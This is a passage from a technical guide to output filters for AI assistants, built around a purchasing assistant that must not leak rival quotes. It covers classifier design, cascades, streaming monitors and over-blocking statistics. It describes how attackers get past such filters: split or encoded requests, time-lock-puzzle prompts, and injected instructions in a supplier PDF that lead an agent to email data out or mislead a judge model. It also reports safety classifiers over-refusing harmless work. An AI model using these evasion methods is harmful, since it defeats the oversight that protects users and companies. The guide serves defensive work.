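Decide whether the draft reveals one supplier's terms to another.
Return BLOCK, ALLOW or REVIEW, and the number of the rule.
If several rules apply, use the one with the lowest number.

DEFINITIONS
Terms: a price, discount, order volume or delivery date.

The filter blocks a draft that states another supplier's terms and sends a draft for review if it hints at those terms without stating them. It allows a draft that mentions only the recipient's terms or our own budget.

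EXAMPLES
"Another supplier has offered us €3.80."    BLOCK, 1
"We have a lower offer on the table."       REVIEW, 2
"Your price is above our budget."           ALLOW, 3
```

The guide advises against words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person, as rule 2 does. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduced accuracy.

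Many companies already have suitable rules in a staff handbook or security manual, and a language model can convert them into this form. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) tested this conversion for a human resources application and a security operations centre. Security engineers reviewed the resulting policies and deployed them after minimal changes.

A filter's rules need to describe what is allowed as carefully as what is prohibited. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched, because the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic later rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the retrained classifier.

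Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't give detection rates from before and after the change. The company also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very probably harmless.

### Examples and thresholds

A classifier has to be trained on labelled examples. Employees can label real responses, but few of these are breaches, and those that are contain the data the company wants to protect. A language model can instead write artificial examples based on the policy. Some of these should repeat the same sentence with different recipients and opposite labels, because otherwise the classifier may learn to react to the sentence and ignore the context.

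*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies this idea to testing image filters. The test pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts. A filter gets credit only if it judges the image correctly under both policies, so a filter that ignores the policy scores zero.

The classifier then gives each response a score for each category, and the developer has to decide where to set the thresholds. If the score *s* is an accurate probability of a breach, blocking makes sense when

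*s* × *M* > (1 − *s*) × *F*

where *M* is the cost of missing a breach and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless response. The threshold is therefore *F* / (*F* + *M*). If leaking a rival's quote costs 99 times as much as delaying a harmless letter, the filter should block at a score of 1%. If a rude sentence costs no more than a delay, the threshold for rudeness should be 50%. A single threshold for both categories would be wrong for at least one of them.

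In practice, a filter's scores are seldom accurate probabilities, and few companies can estimate how much a leak would cost them. A developer can instead choose an acceptable rate of false alarms for each category and set the threshold to match, as with an input filter.

### What to do with a flagged response

Blocking the letter is the simplest option, but the buyer loses all of it because of one sentence. Redaction would leave "Another supplier has offered us [removed] per bracket", which hides the price but still reveals that a rival has made an offer. A language model could rewrite the sentence as "Your price is above our budget", but the filter would have to check the new sentence too.

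Developers can also hand the request to a weaker model when the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 to answer cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers block, and Opus 5 to answer blocked biology requests. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm. Switching models would not protect a rival's quote, because a weaker model can copy a price from its context just as easily.

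Human review suits letters and payments, which can usually wait, but it is too slow for most live chats. A company can handle each category differently, for example by redacting passwords automatically and sending hints about rival offers to the buyer.

### Four ways to check a response

#### Patterns and lists

Some sensitive data has a recognisable form. For example, an international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits. To verify them, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1, but only about one in 97 random strings of the right form does.

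This check can find an account number in a response but can't identify its owner. Software can then look up the number in the supplier register, which would catch a thief's account in a summary of the renewal offer. To detect passwords and access keys, software can compare the response with a protected list of the company's real ones.

Pattern matching is fast and takes little compute, but it works poorly for data with no fixed form. For example, €3.80 could be a rival's quote or a train fare, and a name could be private information in one letter and an ordinary signature in another.

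#### Trained classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard is a series of language models trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) places it among filters built around a fixed set of risk categories. Such a filter might catch a threat in a letter to Norbury, but it would probably let through a rival's price, which is not a general safety risk.

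OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains why traditional classifiers are slow to change. People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier is trained only on the labels, not on the policy's text, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Once trained, though, it can check responses quickly and cheaply.

#### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the text to be judged, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard needs more time and computing power.

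OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which models applied several policies to each text. The larger version got every label right for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller version for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking.

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at ByteDance, tested the larger version independently. They used 1,000 artificial conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model had to name every rule a conversation broke, and its answer counted as wrong if it missed a rule or included an extra one.

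| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Similar rules in invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

When a policy contained exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard gave almost no correct answers if it read the whole policy at once. Asking it about one rule at a time restored most of its performance, partly because the testers had already gathered the relevant exceptions for each rule. A developer could do the same but would need many more model calls, since the policies with exceptions averaged about 29 rules.

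These scores are too strict a measure of whether a filter would block a bad response. The average conversation broke about six rules, so a filter that found five of them would fail the test but could still block the response. Language models wrote the policies and supplied most of the labels, though experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the sample they reviewed.

Context is hard to judge even when the filter has it. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to individual words regardless of who had made the claim. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view.

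A filter that reads a policy can itself be vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI's guide puts the policy in the system message and the text to be judged in the user message. OpenAI separately tested whether a user message could make the models produce a phrase that the system message prohibited. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the general models they were based on.

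OpenAI ran this as a chat test, so it does not measure how often an injection would change a filter's verdict. But the text a filter reviews occupies the same place in the context, so the result is a good reason to test the filter against injections too. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning may include invented material, such as rules that are not in the policy, so a plausible explanation does not prove that a verdict is correct.

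#### Grounding checks

A grounding check compares an answer with its sources. For a summary of the renewal offer, it could work in four steps.

1. A language model splits the summary into separate claims, such as "brackets cost €4 each" and "delivery takes ten days".
2. Software finds the passages in the offer and the contract most relevant to each claim.
3. A second model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not mention it. Ordinary software can compare figures and dates directly.
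4. Software removes unsupported claims, marks them for the buyer, or asks the assistant to try again.

A filter that checks each claim in a response against the source documents would catch a price of €40 where the offer lists €4. It could still miss an omission, such as the contract's condition that €4 applies only to large orders, so it also has to look in the documents for conditions on each claim.

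A false account number in the supplier's PDF would also pass the filter if the summary repeated it. The developer therefore has to decide which source the filter should check each kind of claim against, such as the supplier register for account numbers and the signed contract for current prices.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of classifiers designed to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tests show how a company can build an output filter from written rules and what it costs to run. They do not show how well a filter would protect supplier prices, because the attacks and the policy are different.

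#### The 2025 design

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) started with a constitution, a set of written rules describing prohibited and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the prohibited categories included obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones included explaining school chemistry. The researchers then built the filters in four steps.

1. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests covering all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
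2. Other models translated and paraphrased the examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and wrote new attacks.
3. The researchers trained one classifier on prompts and another on responses, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.
4. They tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false positive rate on long conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

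The output classifier reads only the response. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and software stops the response if this estimate passes the threshold. During training, the estimate after token *t* was

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the classifier's score at that token. The weight ω rose gradually from 0 to 1, so the classifier learned first from each score and later from the highest score so far. The highest score matters because one high score is enough to stop a response, and a low score later cannot undo that.

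The paper reports two main tests, on different systems. In the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all of ten prohibited questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product.

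In a random sample of prompts from that test, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on a model that had only safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

The second test used smaller, improved classifiers with a constitution covering chemical weapons. They cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

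The 3,000-hour human test covered only the prototype, so it does not show that a system that refuses so few requests could withstand the same effort. When Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers on the prototype's constitution, the classifiers let through fewer of the recorded attacks and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the attackers had designed those attacks against the prototype and might have found others that worked on the new version. Anthropic's next paper reports that human testers did find universal jailbreaks for a similar pair of classifiers.

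#### Judging the prompt and response together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the 2025 design. Attackers could split a prohibited request into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier. They could also have the model answer in a code that made sense only with the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive. Splitting requests and disguising answers tends to make the model less capable. The researchers tested two attacks that did both, though the disguises did not depend on the prompt. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other.

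The successor uses an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt and then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, in the context of the whole conversation. It can therefore detect when a harmless-looking word stands for something defined in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training. Because this classifier was larger than the old output classifier, the new system cost about 50% more to run.

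The researchers measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this had much effect.

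The time attackers needed also supports the new design, though there were very few cases. Attackers found four attacks on the old system that worked on all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. They found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

### Cascades

A cascade reduces the cost by using a cheap check on every response and an expensive one only on those the first check flags. The average cost is

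*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive checks and *e* is the share of responses that go on to the second. The first check can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only triggers a second look. It must miss very little, however, since the second check never sees anything the first one passes.

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the initial classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although switching to a newer second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The first classifier used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to read all the traffic.

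They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which reuses activations the protected model has already computed. In their example with one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The simplest kind of probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes as a baseline, averages scores over the whole text. A harmful passage of 50 tokens in a text of 5,000 supplies only 1% of the scores in that average. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens, which is short enough to detect a brief passage but long enough that one unusual token doesn't trigger an alarm.

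In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and the classifier together caught more attacks than either did alone. They tended to make different mistakes, perhaps because the probe reads the protected model's activations while the classifier reads the text.

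| System | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

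The large saving is the clearest result. The evidence on robustness is weaker for any one system, but testers found eight vulnerabilities across the three newer systems, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Some of the tests used different questions and rewards, which may explain part of the difference. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

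The reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own measurement of the older design was 0.073%. Compared with that figure, the final system refuses about a third fewer requests than the older design, and slightly more than the two systems in between.

OpenAI also uses cascades. For biology and self-harm, a small classifier first finds text on the subject, and then a reasoning model applies the detailed policy. This first check looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power, so checking may take a lot of computing power even with cascades.

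A purchasing department could build a much simpler cascade. Software would flag any outgoing letter that contains a price or mentions another supplier, and a language model would check only the flagged letters against the policy. The software would miss a letter that hints at a rival's offer without giving a price or mentioning another supplier, so the developer should test the software on hints as well as open breaches.

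### Checking text while the model writes it

Chat applications usually display an answer as the model produces it, a practice called streaming. Some filters, including Llama Guard, are designed to judge complete texts (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't React*). An application that uses such a filter must either show nothing until the check is finished or risk showing the user text that the filter later flags, such as a rival's price.

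Running such a filter repeatedly on an unfinished answer is wasteful, and the filter has learned only from complete texts. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, instead trained a monitor to judge each new token. The software stops the answer after a set number of tokens it judges harmful. A lower number catches harm earlier but causes more false alarms.

Their monitor read an average of 18% of each response and scored above 0.95 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed harm and false alarms. Filters that read complete responses had comparable scores. But the team labelled every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, so the monitor's classification of any particular word is a poor guide to whether that word is harmful.

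Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard tries to predict harm before it appears. If a letter to Norbury has reached the words "The other supplier's quote was", it does not yet contain a price, but the next few words probably will. To produce training data, the researchers had four language models continue each unfinished answer four times. A safety classifier scored the 16 results, and the average became the target:

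predicted risk = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

StreamGuard learned to estimate this risk from the unfinished text, so it does not have to generate continuations in use. The researchers compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where a response has already become unsafe. On 813 unsafe responses, the 8-billion-parameter versions gave these results:

| Filter | Flagged in time | Flagged late | Missed |
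|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

"In time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a user might already have read most of that sentence. In 91% of the responses, the first unsafe sentence was also the first sentence of the response. The test therefore provides little evidence about long, otherwise harmless answers that reveal a secret near the end, which are the more likely danger for a purchasing assistant.

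Filters are also somewhat less accurate when they judge unfinished text. Across six other test sets, a version of Qwen3Guard that read complete responses had an average F1 score of 83.6 out of 100. The streaming version scored 80.4 and StreamGuard 81.9.

Developers can reduce the risk by holding back each sentence until the filter has checked it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a 25-token sentence adds about half a second, plus the time for the check. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning model alongside the answer and intervenes if the model finds something unsafe. This keeps the delay short, but the user may see the unsafe text first.

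The software that stops a flagged answer also needs testing. During Anthropic's 2025 trial, the classifier correctly flagged harmful content, but a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. As a result, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak.

The purchasing assistant doesn't need to stream its letters to suppliers. Software can hold each draft until the filter has checked all of it, though this means a short wait for the buyer. Streaming is more useful for answers to the buyer's own questions, where the buyer is already entitled to see most of the information and it does less harm if the filter flags a problem after part of the answer has been shown.

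## Where output filters fail

Even a filter that reads the whole letter, its sources and the policy will sometimes block a harmless response or pass one that breaks the rules. Breaches are usually rare, so a filter that looks very accurate in tests can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's assistants produce a million responses, and 0.1% of them break its policy. A filter catches 95% of these 1,000 breaches. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

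| | 1% of harmless responses flagged | 0.1% of harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught | 950 | 950 |
| Breaches missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.7% | 48.7% |

The last row comes from the formula

share of correct alarms = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the share of responses that break the policy, *d* the share of breaches the filter catches and *f* the false positive rate. When breaches are rare, half the alarms are correct only if *f* is about as low as *r*. A company with one breach in 10,000 responses would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Better detection barely helps. If the filter in the first column caught every breach, 9.1% of its alarms would be correct instead of 8.7%.

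A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the filter then misses more breaches. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 95% to 80%. The company avoids 8,991 false alarms but misses another 150 breaches, or about one for every 60 false alarms avoided. The lower threshold is better only if a missed breach does more harm than about 60 false alarms.

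The number of false alarms also determines whether human review is practical. At two minutes per alarm, the filter in the first column would create about 365 hours of work, compared with 65 hours for the one in the second. Reviewers would see more than ten false alarms for each real breach and might start approving responses out of habit. A cascade, in which a second automatic check screens the alarms, can reduce their work. If that check dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real breaches, people would have to review about 1,900 responses instead of 10,940, and nearly half of them would be real breaches. However, the second check would dismiss about 48 real breaches that the filter had caught.

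To estimate *r*, a company has to label a random sample that includes responses the filter passed. The sample must be large, because at a breach rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no breaches.

The share of responses that break the policy also differs between users. If 10% of the responses to one account break it, 91% of the filter's alarms on that account are correct, even at a false positive rate of 1%. Several alarms on the same account therefore deserve attention before isolated ones.

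### Over-blocking in practice

Anthropic's recent models show how over-blocking affects users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards switched users to an older model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to CMOtech UK. The rate can be much higher for people who work in certain fields. In a small test published under the name seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The classifier blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic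 has changed its classifiers since then.

Security researchers had similar complaints. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post that had some connection with cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they were still stricter than ideal.

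Over-blocking can also lower the quality of ordinary work. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of long command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks involved no cybersecurity work. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A false alarm might therefore send a task to a model that is easier to attack. But the safeguards may also have sent most of the attacks to that model, which would make the comparison misleading.

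Reports of missed attacks put pressure on companies to make filters stricter. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that the technique allowed only routine defensive work and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. Over-blocking also has a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), a company founder said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

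Filters have improved, though not steadily. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time on the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42% with the earlier classifiers. But in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks", which it attributed to the model's capabilities, while the company worked to reduce false positives. This fits the argument for setting thresholds according to the harm errors cause, because a missed breach can do more harm when the model is more capable.

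In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, and the company said the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic's figures count both correct and mistaken blocks. A filter can block less because it raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more breaches, so the drop alone cannot confirm that the safeguards are as robust as before.

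Even when a filter blocks far less often, many of its alarms can still be false. The filter in the earlier example raised 10,940 alarms. If it raised 55% fewer and still caught the same 950 breaches, only about 19% of its alarms would be correct.

### Why filters miss breaches

A filter may miss a breach because it lacks context, such as an earlier message that gave a rival a code name. More context seems to help. In Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 tests, attackers took longer to defeat a filter that read the prompt and response together than to defeat filters that read them separately, but too few attacks succeeded to estimate the benefit reliably.

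Harm can also come from several answers combined. Suppose Norbury Steel offers brackets at €4. The purchasing assistant tells Norbury in one message that its offer is the second lowest, and in another that the lowest offer is 20 cents less. Neither message contains the rival's price, but together they reveal that it is €3.80.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests of AgentSentry give only indirect evidence on this problem, because AgentSentry does not filter output. It stopped every fixed attack on short tasks but missed 11 of 96 longer ones. The 96 included injections spread over many items.

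To detect this kind of breach, a filter has to compare several messages, so someone has to store them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards check for patterns of misuse across requests, and that Anthropic keeps many customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is also testing a version that monitors prompts and responses stored on the customer's own systems.

Classifiers are less reliable on languages and formats that are rare in their training data. In Liu's 2026 tests of input filters, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught over two-thirds of the injections in AgentDojo but about a tenth of those in BIPIA, where the texts took a different form. Output classifiers also learn from examples, so they may have the same weakness.

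These tests did not compare languages, so a company has to measure detection in each language it uses. An overall figure can hide a serious gap. If 2% of breaches are in Hungarian and the rest are in English, a filter that catches 95% of the English ones but only half of the Hungarian ones still catches 94.1% overall.

The text under review can also mislead a judge model. If the assistant's summary quotes the white paragraph from the supplier's PDF, the judge receives the injection too. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, user messages overrode the system message about a quarter of the time with the larger model and almost half the time with the smaller one. The tests did not measure whether verdicts changed.

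### What the impossibility proofs cover

Researchers have proved that certain filters cannot work perfectly. Each proof depends on assumptions about the filter, the model or the attacker, although the proofs are often cited as if they applied to every defence.

#### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *LLM Censorship* that a filter based on a text's meaning, rather than its words, cannot work if the model and the recipient may share a code that isn't available to the filter.

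The proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding a user describes. It also assumes that a text that breaks the policy still breaks it when encoded, as long as the recipient can decode it.

1. Take a sentence the filter allows, such as "The meeting is on Tuesday", and one it prohibits, such as a rival's quote.
2. Some reversible code turns the prohibited sentence into the allowed one.
3. The sentence about the meeting could therefore be the quote in disguise, and the filter cannot tell whether it is.
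4. Since the encoded quote breaks the policy, the filter has to prohibit the sentence about the meeting as well.

The same reasoning applies to any sentence the filter allows, so it must either block everything or allow everything.

The proof covers a worst case and does not estimate how often such an attack would succeed. Real models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes. The attacker also has to choose a code without knowing exactly which outputs the filter allows. The proof does not cover input filters, and a filter that reads the whole conversation may find the instructions for the code.

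Glukhov and colleagues argue that input filters face a related problem, because predicting what a set of instructions will do may require running them. They rely on Rice's theorem, which states that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. But virus scanners show how hard it is in practice to predict a program's behaviour when its author wants to hide it.

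They also describe how a user could assemble prohibited content from permitted parts, as Norbury could with the two messages about its offer. A filter that checks each answer separately can miss this, even if it applies fixed rules instead of interpreting meaning.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, as in other areas of computer security. An assistant that has never received a rival's quote cannot leak it, even in encoded form. A company could also restrict the assistant to a list of approved answers, but this would make it much less useful.

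#### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a fast filter can always protect a slower, more powerful model. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve.

An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that takes time to solve. The attacker disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt by using it to determine a text generator's choices between possible words, which are normally random. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

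Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any model, they can construct another that runs at a similar speed and produces harmful outputs that no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof also constructs the standard of harm, which the filter cannot check directly.

Both results assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist, a common assumption in cryptography. More importantly, they show that models with these weaknesses can exist, not that any commercial model has them. The model in the main proof has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what they contain. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws that seemed artificial have appeared in real systems before, including one that let a thief take more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016.

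The result about output filters matters less where harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues say an output filter is trivial to build in such cases. For example, software can easily compare the prices in a plain letter with a list of rival quotes. Harm is much harder to recognise in their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics.

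The main proof also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals, so it does not establish how well a probe could work. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement cannot be left entirely to an external filter, which is a reason to train the model as well.

#### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They proved that, if prompts form one connected space and include both safe and unsafe ones, the wrapper cannot have all three of these properties:

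- **Continuity:** similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts.
- **Utility preservation:** the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- **Completeness:** after rewriting, every prompt leads to a safe response.

Let *f*(*x*) measure how unsafe the model's response to prompt *x* is, and count any value below a threshold τ as safe. Let *D*(*x*) be the rewritten prompt. Imagine gradually changing a safe prompt into an unsafe one until the score first reaches τ, at a prompt called *z*. Every prompt just before *z* is safe, so the wrapper leaves it unchanged. Because the wrapper cannot make a sudden jump, it has to leave *z* unchanged too:

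*D*(*z*) = *z*, so *f*(*D*(*z*)) = τ

The score at *z* is not below τ, so the wrapper is not complete.

On its own, this result has little practical importance, because it guarantees only that some prompt sits exactly on the threshold. If the developer sets τ well below the level of serious harm, that prompt may do no damage. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger near *z* rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it. They report seeing such a rise in two models.

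Real prompts also consist of separate words, so nobody can change one continuously into another. Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps between prompts mathematically. They also show that, for a finite set of prompts, a wrapper that makes every prompt safe and leaves safe prompts alone must turn some different prompts into the same one. But a wrapper can do this without any loss to legitimate users by replacing every attack with the same harmless prompt.

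The theorem does not cover output filters or classifiers that only block a prompt. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's architecture and human review. *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, a guide from the security vendor HOL, gives the same warning about the theorem's scope. The proof checker Lean verified the mathematics, but that does not show that a real defence meets the theorem's assumptions.

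### Harmless wording and unauthorised actions

A filter for harmful content can work exactly as intended and still miss a successful injection. Suppose the white paragraph makes the purchasing assistant send this email to an outside address:

`Please find attached the price comparison you asked for. Kind regards.`

The email is polite, contains nothing dangerous, and would be acceptable if the assistant sent it to the finance team. It is a leak only because of its attachment and recipient.

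| What the assistant produces | Is the wording harmful? | Is the action authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| A price comparison sent to the finance team | No | Yes |
| The same comparison sent to an unknown address | No | No |
| A payment order with a thief's account number | No | No |
| A summary, for the buyer, of a threatening email | Possibly | Yes |

A content filter might pass the first three and block the last, even though the buyer has a good reason to read it. Strong results against requests for weapons information are therefore little evidence that a filter will stop prompt injection. Checking whether the agent completed the user's original task may not reveal the problem either, because an agent can complete it and also carry out the injected instruction, as GPT-5 often did in INFUSE.

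A filter has to check the proposed tool call as well as the text to catch an unauthorised action. Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). HOL's guide recommends comparing each action with the user's task, the policy, the destination and the requested permissions. The check does not need to establish whether an injection occurred. If an agent reviewing code tries to send login keys to an outside server, the software should stop it even if the cause is an ordinary mistake.

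HOL sells a product that checks agents' actions, but acknowledges in its guide that these checks can also fail. They may block an unusual step that the task requires, or miss a harmful series of steps that each look normal. It suggests recording alarms at first without blocking anything, because developers may quickly turn off a check that interrupts legitimate work.

False alarms add up quickly when a filter checks each of an agent's tool calls. If a task needs 50 calls and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter will interrupt about 39% of harmless tasks. If the chance is 0.1%, it will interrupt about 5%.

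An attacker can also invent a reason for an action. According to HOL's guide, Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian argue that attackers can create a context in which a prohibited transfer of data appears legitimate, while stricter rules also block legitimate transfers. For instance, the attacker might write in the supplier's PDF that the outside address belongs to the company's new auditor. A classifier that relies on the PDF could then approve the email. Software that looks up the auditor's address in the company's own records would not depend on the attacker's claim.

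## Testing the defences together and running them in an organisation

A company that has restricted its assistant and added filters still needs to know how well these defences work together against a determined attacker. Published results for single defences are a poor guide. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

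### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic tests its models with and without their safeguards and publishes the results in system cards, the reports it releases with new models. In July 2026, it reported three such tests for Claude Opus 5. The browser test had 129 simulated environments, each with an injection the model was certain to encounter, and the attacker made ten attempts at each.

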